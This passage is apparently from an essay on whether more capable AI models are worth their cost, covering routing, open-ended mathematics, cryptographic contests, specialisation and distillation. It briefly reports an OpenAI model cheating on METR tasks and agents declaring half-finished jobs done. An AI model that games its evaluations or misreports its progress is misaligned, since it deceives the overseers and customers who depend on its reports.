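The reply is that a buyer can start with the small model and switch to a stronger one if it fails, which is a simple form of routing. If a program fails its tests, for example, the developer can give the job to a better model and lose only a few minutes. A buyer who rents models doesn't need to own the extra capability in advance. Using the stronger model from the start is then worth no more than the delay and damage it would prevent, which may be almost nothing.

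When failures are easy to notice and undo, it makes sense to try a weaker model first and call a stronger one only if the weaker one fails. This is a good argument against using the best model by default, but it doesn't show that surplus intelligence has no value. Most requests don't need the stronger model's extra capability, but some do, whichever model tries them first, so the plan only works if a stronger model is available.

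The plan fails when nobody notices the error. Without information that two medicines interact, a small model has no basis for treating a question about them as hard and passing it on. If it identified six of the ten very hard requests and passed them on, the pharmacy would still lose $8,000 on the other four. Recognising a hard case often takes the same knowledge as solving it, so the cases a weak model fails to pass on may well be the ones that most needed a stronger model.

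Chen and colleagues give some evidence that models are poor at noticing their own failures. Agents on long tasks sometimes declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal, and research has found that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without an external check. Customers won't always provide that check. On Goedecke's imaginary website, people who can't sign up may leave without complaining, and the owner will see only slightly lower numbers.

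Stronger models also make errors that go unnoticed. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI published a set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day. The error was found quickly, but few business reports get as much scrutiny as a new mathematical proof.

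Automatic checks can fail too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it. According to Metavert, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. A firm that used the same kind of automatic scoring to decide when to call in a stronger model would have accepted the cheated work.

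A firm can estimate how many failures it is missing by having an expert or a more capable model review a random sample of the answers that looked fine. If one answer in a thousand contains a serious hidden error, the firm will need to review about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the reviewer will have to be good enough to recognise it.

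## Open-ended and competitive tasks

Premise 3 assumes that a task's demands stay roughly the same. This is true of a pharmacy, even though it may struggle to find out what those demands are, because its customers don't start asking harder questions when a model answers their current ones well. In research, by contrast, people move on from solved problems to ones that nobody can solve yet. In a lawsuit or a chess match, how well someone has to perform depends on the opponent.

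### Work that never finishes

A task is *open-ended* if a better result is always possible or if each answer opens new questions. The search for large prime numbers is open-ended because there is no largest prime, as Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago. Mathematics as a whole can't run out of questions, because logicians proved in the 1930s that no fixed procedure can settle every question about whole numbers.

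Proving a single theorem isn't an open-ended task, because once someone has proved it, a cleverer mathematician may find a shorter proof but can't make the theorem more true. So each problem in mathematics can require a particular level of ability while no level is enough for all of them.

In 2026 AI systems moved far up that list of problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Damon Binder, an AI-risk researcher who writes as djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a full year was four. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) quotes his figures for the top 300, which show that AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 problems in 2026, while people working alone resolved seven.

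Binder found no evidence that the AI systems were mostly searching for counterexamples, which takes patience more than insight. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in his top 300, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

Binder recalls that a few years ago people mocked the leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. By the middle of 2025, models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. That was already far more mathematics than anyone needs to split a bill or compare mortgages. Later improvements were surplus for those purposes, but they produced proofs, including November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

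Money doesn't seem to explain the difference. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the 372 results that OpenAI released in October. They estimate very roughly that each took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Plenty of people could have spent that much on an earlier model, so the new results are good evidence that greater capability mattered. (The estimate leaves out the cost of training the model, which was far larger.)

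According to the same release, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and described 63% of the 372 results as full solutions. The model therefore fully solved only about 6% of the problems it tried and had no surplus intelligence for the rest.

### What the proofs are worth outside mathematics

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. The standard method takes time proportional to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of data points. The new method replaces log *n* with (log *n*) to the power of roughly 0.9999999999999. On a billion data points, that would reduce the time by less than one part in a trillion, even if the new method had no extra overhead. Mathematicians care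 about the result because nobody had improved on *n* log *n* since the 1960s.

Other results are closer to practical subjects. OpenAI broke a 48-year-old barrier in the packing of spheres in many dimensions. In Scientific American, the mathematics writer Jack Murtagh connects sphere packing with the methods that keep text messages from turning to gibberish. But an advance in a subject with practical applications doesn't necessarily improve those applications.

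Aaronson expects some of the 372 results to lead to something useful once mathematicians understand the ideas behind them, but hardly anyone understood any of them when he wrote. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a slightly better approximate answer is very hard to compute. She found OpenAI's proof of it so badly written that she needed an AI's help to read it. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston as saying that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. By that standard, the machines produced much less in 2026 than the counts suggest. But they fell short because they explained their results badly, which is a reason to want models that are better at explaining.

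The economics writer Davies (2026), in *mathematics and compounding*, doubts that the pace can last. He points out that if AI replaces all the world's lawyers by 2030, it can't replace them again in 2031. He thinks AI may soon solve nearly every problem that mathematicians find interesting, after which progress would be only as fast as people think of new ones. Machines could pose their own problems, but he thinks solving problems that no human understands would waste computing unless someone can check that the solutions have a real-world use.

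Left to Solve, a website where people set AI agents to work on mathematics, lists 57,410 open problems. The length of this list doesn't refute Davies, because most of the problems may interest hardly anyone. With an endless supply of questions, more ability will always produce more answers, but people may not want them. A new record prime, for example, is useless to almost everybody. However, the exception Davies allows for real-world uses could be large, since people can use a faster algorithm without understanding why it works, just as they can with a drug.

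### When an opponent sets the requirement

A digital signature shows that a message came from its supposed sender and that nobody has altered it. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team designed HAWK, an experimental signature system, to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

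In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, divides the work by about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

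HAWK did not change between June and July. It had been good enough against everyone who had tried to break it, until a more capable attacker tried. Premise 3 fails in a contest because the requirement depends on the opponent, so a defender can fall below it without getting any worse.

Even when the intelligence a task requires depends on the opponent, that requirement can have a ceiling. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) notes that Anthropic published a second result, very different in quality, on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Mythos Preview improved only on attacks against a deliberately weakened version. No amount of intelligence can break some defences. A one-time pad scrambles a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. If its users follow those rules, an eavesdropper learns nothing except the message's length.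 Such defences are rare because they are inconvenient, and most security depends on what attackers can't yet do.

The evidence from ordinary software is less clear. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people had thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they had seen tests of an early version, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

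Epoch AI couldn't tell how much Mythos Preview had improved at finding software flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in May was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free usage to organisations securing their software, so they may have just searched harder. In curl, a code library that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The library's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. The earlier tools may have been just as good, or curl may have had so few flaws left that even a perfect searcher would have found little.

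Epoch AI thinks that if models this good at exploiting flaws became widely available, defenders would have to repair their software much faster. But they might not have to match every improvement in attacks. Lohn (2026) found in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that small increases in the number or quality of defences can make up for much larger growth in attacks.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose an attack has to get past three independent defences, with a 10% chance at each, so one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If attackers launch ten times as many attacks, a fourth defence cancels out the increase. Cleverer attacks are harder to offset. If they have a 50% chance at each defence, one in eight gets past all three, and the defender needs ten defences in total to bring this back to about one in 1,000.

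### Chess with a handicap

Chess players have ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached. According to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the best programs now have ratings above 3600. Komodo, probably the strongest program in 2016, had 3358. The formula gives these results for games from an equal position:

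| Game | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| Komodo (3358) against Carlsen (2882) | 94% |
| A program rated 3600 against Carlsen (2882) | 98% |
| A program rated 3600 against Komodo (3358) | 80% |

Programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs, so the comparisons with Carlsen are rough. Switching from Komodo to the newer program, which is rated 242 points higher, would raise a player's expected score against Carlsen by only about 4 percentage points. Against Komodo, it would raise the expected score from 50% to 80%. Whether the extra points are surplus therefore depends on the opponent.

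The value of extra strength also depends on the starting position. Alexander noted that today's chess programs can give top humans a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, which is most of the value of a knight or bishop, conventionally three pawns. A program needs that extra strength to win with fewer pieces, but it hardly matters in an equal game against a human, which the program would win anyway.

Few contests outside chess begin with equal forces. A small firm may face a rival with ten times its budget, and a hospital may have two people defending thousands of computers. Intelligence that would be surplus in an equal contest could make up for such a disadvantage, but only up to a point, since even a brilliant chess player can't checkmate with only a king.

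### Gains that cancel out

Suppose two firms are in court over $1 million, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined skill. They start equal, at 50% each. If one firm doubles its skill by using a better model, its chance rises to two-thirds, and the improvement is worth about $167,000. If the other firm then buys the same model, both are back at 50%, and neither is better off despite having paid for more intelligence.

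Each firm still had a good reason to buy, since its chance would have fallen to one-third if it had refused. So more intelligence can be valuable to each buyer even if it is worth nothing to the buyers as a group.

In some contests, the gains don't fully cancel out. Better lawyers on both sides may help a court reach the right verdict, and firms that compete on price leave their customers better off. The attack on HAWK benefited the public because researchers published it before anyone relied on the system. Binder draws a similar contrast between Go and mathematics. Professional Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the machines become, because Go is a contest between people. In mathematics, a proof settles a question permanently, and everyone can build on the result.

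### Long plans in an unpredictable world

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that being smarter than a rival is of little use in long-range strategy when neither can predict far enough ahead. They compare this to weather forecasting. Over days or weeks, heavy computation does much better than simple methods. But for a particular day next year, the best forecast is roughly the seasonal average, which anybody can look up. Irreducible error grows as the forecast reaches further ahead, until a simple rule does as well as the most sophisticated forecaster.

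Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to have its biggest advantage in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. They expect much less advantage, if any, in running a company or a country. They also argue that humans competing against an AI with long-range plans would have AI engineers and advisers of their own, which would be like having extra pieces in chess.

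Their evidence from human careers is weak. They cite army test scores for Swedish men, in which doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85, and members of parliament 0.7. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But in the same data, chief executives' average scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 for firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 for mid-sized firms and 0.85 for the largest. Pay nearly triples over the same range. Boards also choose executives for other qualities, and that selection can hide the value of extra intelligence, as it can in other jobs. The Swedish study of top earners found no such gap between doctors and members of parliament.

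Barak and Edelman answer part of this in a footnote. They argue that, given how much companies pay their chief executives, it would be odd if they could do better simply by hiring cleverer ones. This is a fair point about the people available, but it applies less to an AI, since a board may have trouble finding one person with exceptional intelligence and everything else the job needs.

A reader of the essay objected that scientists also plan for the long term. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The objection helps to show that Barak and Edelman's argument depends on unpredictability rather than length. Claude's November proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but no war or change of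 government during the work could have made a later line false.

Barak and Edelman also doubted that trial-and-error training would work well for long tasks, because the chance of reaching a reward can shrink with each extra step. AI agents have since learned to do tasks that take a skilled person many hours, so this was less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2022. But company strategies take years to succeed or fail, and nobody has yet fairly tested AI on them.

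Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call a task open-ended if there is no clear way to check the result, so a proof that a computer can check counts as verifiable even though mathematics never ends. The gap is a good reason not to infer from the proofs of 2026 that AI will soon be brilliant at diplomacy, but it doesn't support the idea that extra intelligence is useless. If AI is still poor at unverifiable work, it has no surplus intelligence there, and improvement could be worth a lot. Kapoor and colleagues' stronger reason for expecting slow effects is that people and organisations take time to change, which is a shortage of a complement to intelligence.

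### How much a small advantage is worth

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replies to a different argument for small returns. Many problems become much harder as they grow. If a problem with *n* parts takes 2^*n* steps, for example, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more part in the same time. Naam and others conclude that even a far more powerful mind would solve only slightly larger problems, earn slightly larger rewards and have little effect on the world.

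Gwern disputes nearly every step. People seldom need a perfect answer, and a nearly perfect one can take far less computation. Finding the shortest route through a large set of cities is very hard, yet by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. This shows that a machine can do well on a hard problem without solving it perfectly, but also that a more intelligent planner could improve very little on that route.

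Gwern's better point is that small improvements can bring large rewards, particularly in competition. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. Shipping companies keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit, so a firm that takes in $100 million and spends $97 million would raise its profit by a third if better planning saved it $1 million. Rivals could eventually copy the improvement and cut their prices until the extra profit was gone, which would pass the benefit to customers.

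Small advantages also add up over repeated contests. Gwern calculates that if Komodo won 94% of its games against Carlsen, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The effect is greater when the advantage is smaller and the contest is longer. A player with a 51% chance of winning each round would win a majority of 101 rounds about 58% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 rounds about 98% of the time.

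This works only if the rounds are independent and luck has time to average out. A trading firm that makes thousands of small trades a day nearly meets those conditions. Barak and Edelman's argument is much stronger for a firm that doesn't meet them because its future depends on whether a war closes its main market. Even then, a clever manager who can't predict the war can spread sales across several countries beforehand. People often protect themselves against events they can't foresee, and some do it better than others. Gwern quotes a stronger claim attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, "All processes that are unstable we shall control," which is too optimistic about wars. Running a company also involves thousands of smaller decisions about prices, hiring and repairs, where results arrive within weeks and a slightly better judge can gain a little each time.

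## One system used for many tasks

A manager may ask the same AI model about prices, hiring and repairs, and the model may be far more capable than some of these tasks require but not capable enough for others. Under Premise 4, this cannot happen, because people use a system only for tasks it already does as well as anyone could usefully want. If that premise is false, a few requests can require capability that most do not.

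Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than its Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is the model to use when a task is difficult, complex or long. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement. Still, a person could easily be right to want Fable 5.2 even if its extra ability helped with only one task in a week.

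### How steps add up to a slope

Hao and Merrill (2026) express this idea as a formula in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*. Each buyer has a *reservation quality*, the lowest model quality they will pay for. Below that level the model is worthless to them, and above it further quality adds nothing, so the model's value to each buyer rises in a single step as quality increases.

Buyers differ, though, in the minimum quality they will accept. Raising quality from 10 to 11 does nothing for a buyer who needed 4 or a buyer who needs 50, but it wins everyone who needed something between 10 and 11. With enough buyers, demand rises gradually with quality, even though each buyer has a single threshold. The same is true of one person with many tasks that need different levels of quality.

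The steepness of the slope depends on how many demanding buyers there are. Hao and Merrill assume a power law, in which the density of buyers with reservation quality *r* is proportional to

1 / r^(1 + γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) sets how quickly buyers thin out as their requirements rise. At γ = 1, buyers who need a quality of 20 are a quarter as common as buyers who need 10. At γ = 0 they are half as common, and at γ = −0.77 they are nearly as common. Adding up the buyers from a quality of 1 to a quality of *q* gives

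f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ

or ln *q* when γ = 0. Hao and Merrill take the highest price a token could fetch to be proportional to this number, so *f* measures demand by price and not by the volume of tokens sold. The table shows what happens when quality doubles from 10 to 20.

| γ | f(10) | f(20) | Rise in demand | Rise in the seller's best possible revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 6% | 11% |
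| 0 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 30% | 69% |
| −0.77 | 6.35 | 11.74 | 85% | 242% |

Revenue rises faster than *f* because a seller with a better model can charge more and also sell more tokens. (The last column ignores the cost of running the model.)

When γ is 1, *f* can never exceed 1, so a model of quality 10 already satisfies 90% of everyone who will ever buy. In that case, the general claim that further intelligence adds nothing is nearly true. When γ is 0, each doubling of quality adds as many new buyers as the previous doubling, without limit. When γ is negative, each doubling adds more new buyers than the one before.

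On Hao and Merrill's assumptions, doubling quality takes about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data if methods don't improve. Training then needs about a hundred times as much computing, and producing each token needs about ten times as much. Hardly any company would pay for that much computing to get 6% more demand, but some might to get 85% more.

### Where the figure of −0.77 comes from

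Hao and Merrill inferred the figure of −0.77 from what AI companies do, not from data on buyers. They used Epoch AI's estimates that, each year, the computing used in training grows fivefold, a dollar buys 37% more computing, and better methods triple what a given amount of computing can achieve. They then solved for the γ at which fivefold growth would equal their upper limit on growth for a company that maximises profit.

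So demand would have to match the −0.77 figure for the companies' spending to make sense. It may, but the companies may also be overspending, or spending to keep up with one another.

There also seems to be a slip in the calculation. The fivefold figure is for computing, but Hao and Merrill compare it with a formula for dollars. If a dollar buys 37% more computing each year, fivefold growth in computing takes only about 3.65 times as many dollars. With that figure, the break-even γ is about −0.62, and doubling quality raises demand by 71%. The correction also affects their conclusion that spending is growing too fast if γ is 0, because 3.65 is below their upper limit for that case, which is growth of 4.11 times a year.

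They also apply their theory to Altman's argument that investment can keep growing exponentially because the value of intelligence is "super-exponential". They doubt that this phrase is well defined, but they find that exponential growth in spending could be profitable even if demand levels off somewhat, provided that hardware or training methods also improve exponentially and training data doesn't run out. If hardware stopped improving, their limit would be growth of 4.66 times a year even at γ = −1, where demand rises in direct proportion to quality.

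Hao and Merrill assume that the seller has a monopoly, and say that competition could change how a company should behave. The assumption matters a great deal for premise 4. With one seller and one model, a buyer who needs a quality of 4 has to buy a model of quality 20. If a rival sells a model of quality 4 for a tenth of the price, that buyer will switch, and only the buyers who need the extra quality will keep paying for it.

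### Many narrow systems instead of one

A defender of premise 4 can go further and argue that if every task had its own system, each just good enough for its job, nobody would need spare capability.

Before chatbots became popular, Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general intelligence can be a collection of AI services rather than a single mind. The collection would include services that develop new services, so it could grow to cover nearly any task. He also argued that AI systems provide value through their services, and that a single general agent would offer nothing compelling beyond that.

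Drexler thinks some services should know about more than their own job. One of his examples is translation, which extensive knowledge of the world can improve. The French noun for "trunk" depends on whether the trunk belongs to an elephant, a car or a tree, so a translator has to know something about all three to translate a sentence about a wet trunk. A system with a narrow purpose can therefore have a high task requirement.

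The service that develops new services presumably needs more capability than the everyday ones. When no existing service can do a task, the developing service has to understand the task and build a system for it, which may well take more capability than the finished system needs. Drexler's arrangement could keep surplus capability out of the everyday services, but only if the service that develops them is very capable.

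Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue more forcefully for specialists. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" is a system that can learn to beat people at anything people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks, not by how many it can already do.

Goldfeder and colleagues base their case mainly on limited resources. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks has less for each. Training a system on several tasks at once can also make it worse at them if they compete for the same capacity, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold as a specialist that made dramatic gains by concentrating on one scientific problem. They think an AI that had to predict protein structures and also fold laundry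 would probably do worse at each than a specialist.

Tasks can be harder to separate than proteins and laundry, which have almost nothing in common. A contract and a customer's complaint, for example, both take careful reading. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. General-purpose models can also do very specialised work. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

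They add that some apparently general models are specialised internally, because they send each input to a particular subset of their parameters. That seems right, but it gives little support to premise 4. Someone who uses such a model has access to all of its specialised parts, and most are idle on any one request. Surplus capability therefore adds little computation to each request, which is a reason to have more of it.

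### What specialists can do in law

Harvey, which supplies AI to law firms, has tested how much specialisation helps. For its *Tenet Research Preview*, it further trained Kimi K3, a general open-weight model, on legal work. By Harvey's own figures, the trained model fully completed almost twice as many unseen legal tasks as the original, a gain of 9 percentage points. Harvey also trained a much smaller model on a simulated law firm's past work. That model searched the firm's records about as well as frontier models did, and each query cost 90% less.

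This is good evidence that a cheaper specialist can do a frontier model's job in a limited area. However, both specialists began as general models and took effort to make. The Kimi K3 project alone used about 150 high-end chips over two months, along with example tasks that human experts helped write.

A specialized system that costs $50,000 to build and saves 50 cents per request pays for itself after 100,000 requests. A large retailer may get that many questions about late deliveries, but not about whether its lease makes it responsible for a burst pipe in a Portuguese warehouse. Rare tasks may be numerous in total, but each is too uncommon to justify its own system, so a more general system has to handle them.

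### How routing works

Anyone with several models also has to decide which of them gets each request. *Routing* means sending each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it and passing the harder ones to a stronger model. A typical system works like this:

1. A request arrives, along with any documents it needs.
2. Something estimates whether the cheap model can handle it. This may be a fixed rule, a separate small model or the cheap model itself.
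3. If the estimate is high enough, the cheap model does the work. If not, the strong model does.
4. In some systems, a check on the cheap model's answer can still send the request to the strong one.

The Wall Street Journal reported on July 24, 2026 that American companies were using cheaper models for part of their work. According to 凤凰网科技's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a Chinese article about that report, Harvey uses GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for everyday tasks. GLM-5.2 has a tool for judging whether a task is too hard. If it is, the system automatically switches to Claude Fable 5. Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, said the company was trying several such arrangements to cut costs substantially while maintaining or improving performance.

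Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for customers, tested a related arrangement with Harvey on 100 legal tasks. Experts wrote criteria for each task, and a model passed only if its work met all of them. In one set-up, an earlier model, GLM 5.1, could ask Claude Opus 4.7 for advice whenever it chose.

| Set-up | Tasks passed out of 100 | Cost of the run | Cost per task passed |
|---|---|---|---|
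| GLM 5.1 alone | 12 | $121 | $10 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 | $20 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 | $68 |

GLM 5.1 called Opus 4.7 for advice an average of 0.83 times per task, usually when checking its work. It then continued the task itself, so Opus 4.7 never took over the whole job the way Fable 5 does in Harvey's system.

A lead of four tasks in 100 could easily be luck, and Fireworks AI has an interest in showing that open-weight models do well. So the test is weak evidence that the pair is better than Opus 4.7 alone, but much better evidence that the pair can do roughly as well for 39% of the cost.

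Compared with using GLM 5.1 alone, adding the stronger model's advice tripled the cost and raised the number of tasks passed from 12 to 18, at about $41 for each additional task. A law firm would probably consider that good value, given lawyers' hourly rates.

Routing can also split a single job between models. 凤凰网科技 reports that Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, built a web browser from scratch in two ways. Using GPT-5.5 throughout cost slightly more than $10,000, while combining Cursor's own Composer model with Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1,339. According to the article, the most complex tasks still need the strongest models for planning and review.

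### What a router needs

Buying access to several models doesn't save money by itself. State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) points out that something has to decide, task by task, when to use a cheaper one. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 Salesforce's head, Marc Benioff, was still wishing for a "smart router" that could do this. His company expected to pay Anthropic about $300 million that year.

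The choice of model for each request has to be reliable. Suppose a firm gets 1,000 requests, of which 100 are hard. The cheap model costs 1 cent per request and fails on all the hard ones, while the strong model costs 10 cents and never fails. Sending everything to the strong model costs $100. A perfect router, which sends only the hard requests to the strong model, would cut that to $19.

Now suppose the router correctly classifies nine out of ten easy requests and nine out of ten hard ones. It sends 90 of the hard requests and 90 of the easy ones to the strong model, so half of the strong model's work is unnecessary. The bill is only $26.20, but the other ten hard requests go to the cheap model, which fails on them. If each failure costs the firm $5, the total is $76.20, and routing still costs less than using the strong model for everything. If each failure costs $10, the total is $126.20,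 and using the strong model for everything would have cost less.

The firm could set the router to pass on more of the doubtful cases. That would reduce failures but increase the bill, and the right balance depends on how much a failure costs the firm. The approach also depends on whether the router can identify doubtful cases, which is hard for a weak model if it lacks the knowledge needed to recognize why a case is difficult.

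The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that introducing a router at the telecoms company AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks, such as coding, by as much as 56%, while quality fell by only 2%. This may be an excellent trade, but a 2% fall could mean slightly worse work on every task or complete failure on one task in fifty. A company should find out which before deciding whether the saving is worth it.

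Checking whether a cheaper model is good enough takes work. Lindy, a company that makes AI assistants, moved from Claude to a cheaper model. According to Digital Today, its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said the move took "100 times more work than expected". The main difficulties were checking how well the new model did in real use and rewriting its instructions. A firm that uses a router has to test at least two models this way, and it may have to repeat the tests whenever it replaces one.

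A router also needs a stronger model that can do the work it passes on. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* rates how well models write business documents, with Claude Fable 5 at 1,587 and GLM-5.2 at 1,266. If these ratings work like chess ratings, Fable 5's documents would beat GLM-5.2's in about 86% of comparisons, so Harvey's system has a clearly better model to call on for documents.

Legal work is harder for both models. On a version of Harvey's legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fully passed 14.2% of tasks and GLM-5.2 passed 7.5%. Even if the two never passed the same task, a router that always chose the right model would still fail at least 78% of the tasks. Newer models also fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its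 employees, so tasks like these still have to go to a person.

Routing therefore makes premise 4 true of the cheap model but not of the buyer. The buyer still has hard tasks to do, but no longer pays for the strong model on most of the easy ones.

### Using a strong model to train a cheaper one

Companies can also save money by using a strong model to train a cheaper one, a method called *distillation*. The company collects many typical requests and has the strong model, the "teacher", answer them. It then trains a smaller model, the "student", to give the same answers and uses it for everyday work.

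In some versions, the student also learns the probability the teacher assigns to each answer. For example, the teacher might give a customer's message a 70% chance of being a complaint, 25% of being a refund request and 5% of being a compliment. A student given only the label "complaint" would not learn that the message was more likely to be a refund request than a compliment.

At the prices in the routing example, the teacher's answers to 100,000 requests cost $10,000. The student then saves 9 cents per request, so the company recovers that money after about 111,000 requests, and the cost of training a little later. Over 10 million requests, the teacher alone would cost $1 million. The student would cost $100,000 to run, plus $10,000 for the teacher's answers and the cost of training. The student is cheaper because the company pays for the teacher's extra capability only during training.

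The student learns to handle only the kinds of request in its training data, and it also copies the teacher's mistakes. If customers start asking about something new, the company will probably need the teacher again.

A model can sometimes improve by learning from its own work instead of from a more capable model. Harvey had GLM-5.2 look for risks in the huge collections of documents that lawyers review before one company buys another. Using software that let it delegate parts of the search to other AI agents, the model met 46.1% of the experts' criteria. Harvey then trained it on its own attempts that had covered the documents well, and the figure rose to 60.1%, largely because the model learned to delegate more of the reading.

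A strong model can also help pick out the good attempts. In another training project, Harvey wanted to use a cheap model, GPT-5 Mini, to grade legal work. It compared GPT-5 Mini's grades with those of two frontier models, then used GPT-5 Mini for its final evaluations. Harvey needed the frontier models to show that the cheap grader could be trusted, but not to do all the grading.

Judging a strong model's value by how many requests it handles leaves out benefits like these. In the example with 10 million requests, the teacher answered about 1% as many requests as the student and earned its owner $10,000, but it saved the customer nearly $900,000 before training costs.

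## When extra intelligence costs more or makes results worse

Premise 5 is that surplus intelligence brings no side benefits, such as speed or lower cost. It could be wrong in either direction, since the surplus might save a buyer money, or might waste it and even spoil work that a weaker system would have done well.

Economists say that a good has *free disposal* if its owner can get rid of any unwanted amount at no cost. For example, a cashier who speaks Portuguese can serve English-speaking customers as well as a colleague who speaks only English, because she doesn't have to use her Portuguese. If AI capability had free disposal, a more capable system could always do what a weaker one would do, so it would never be the worse choice at the same price.

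More capable models usually cost more and can do more damage. They may also use abilities the task doesn't require, for example by carrying out a long analysis when a short answer would be better.

### Price per token and price per task

Sellers charge by the token, so the cost of a finished task depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price of each. Goedecke thinks the smartest model is often the cheapest. If a model costs five times as much per token but solves the problem with a tenth of the tokens, it does the job for half the money.

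If the buyer can recognise a failed attempt and keeps trying until one succeeds, the average cost of a finished task is

price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per million tokens, uses a million tokens per attempt and always succeeds. A model that costs $5 per million tokens and also always succeeds costs less per task only if it uses fewer than 200,000 tokens. If the cheap model succeeds half the time, each completed task costs $2 on average, and the expensive model can use up to 400,000 tokens before it costs more.

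A stronger model can save a lot by taking fewer steps, because an agent normally rereads the whole history of a job at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent reads 210,000 tokens over 20 steps but only 55,000 over 10. Halving the number of steps therefore cuts the reading by almost three-quarters. (Sellers often give a discount on text the model has already read, which makes the saving smaller.)

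Goedecke cites *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, in which Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems. Their results support him only in part. Kimi K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy, while GPT-5 did well with few tokens. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and across the eight models, higher token use generally went with higher accuracy, whereas Goedecke's arithmetic depends on more accurate models using fewer tokens. The models that used more tokens overall also used more on the 230 problems that every model solved, so Bai and colleagues conclude that token use depends largely on the model.

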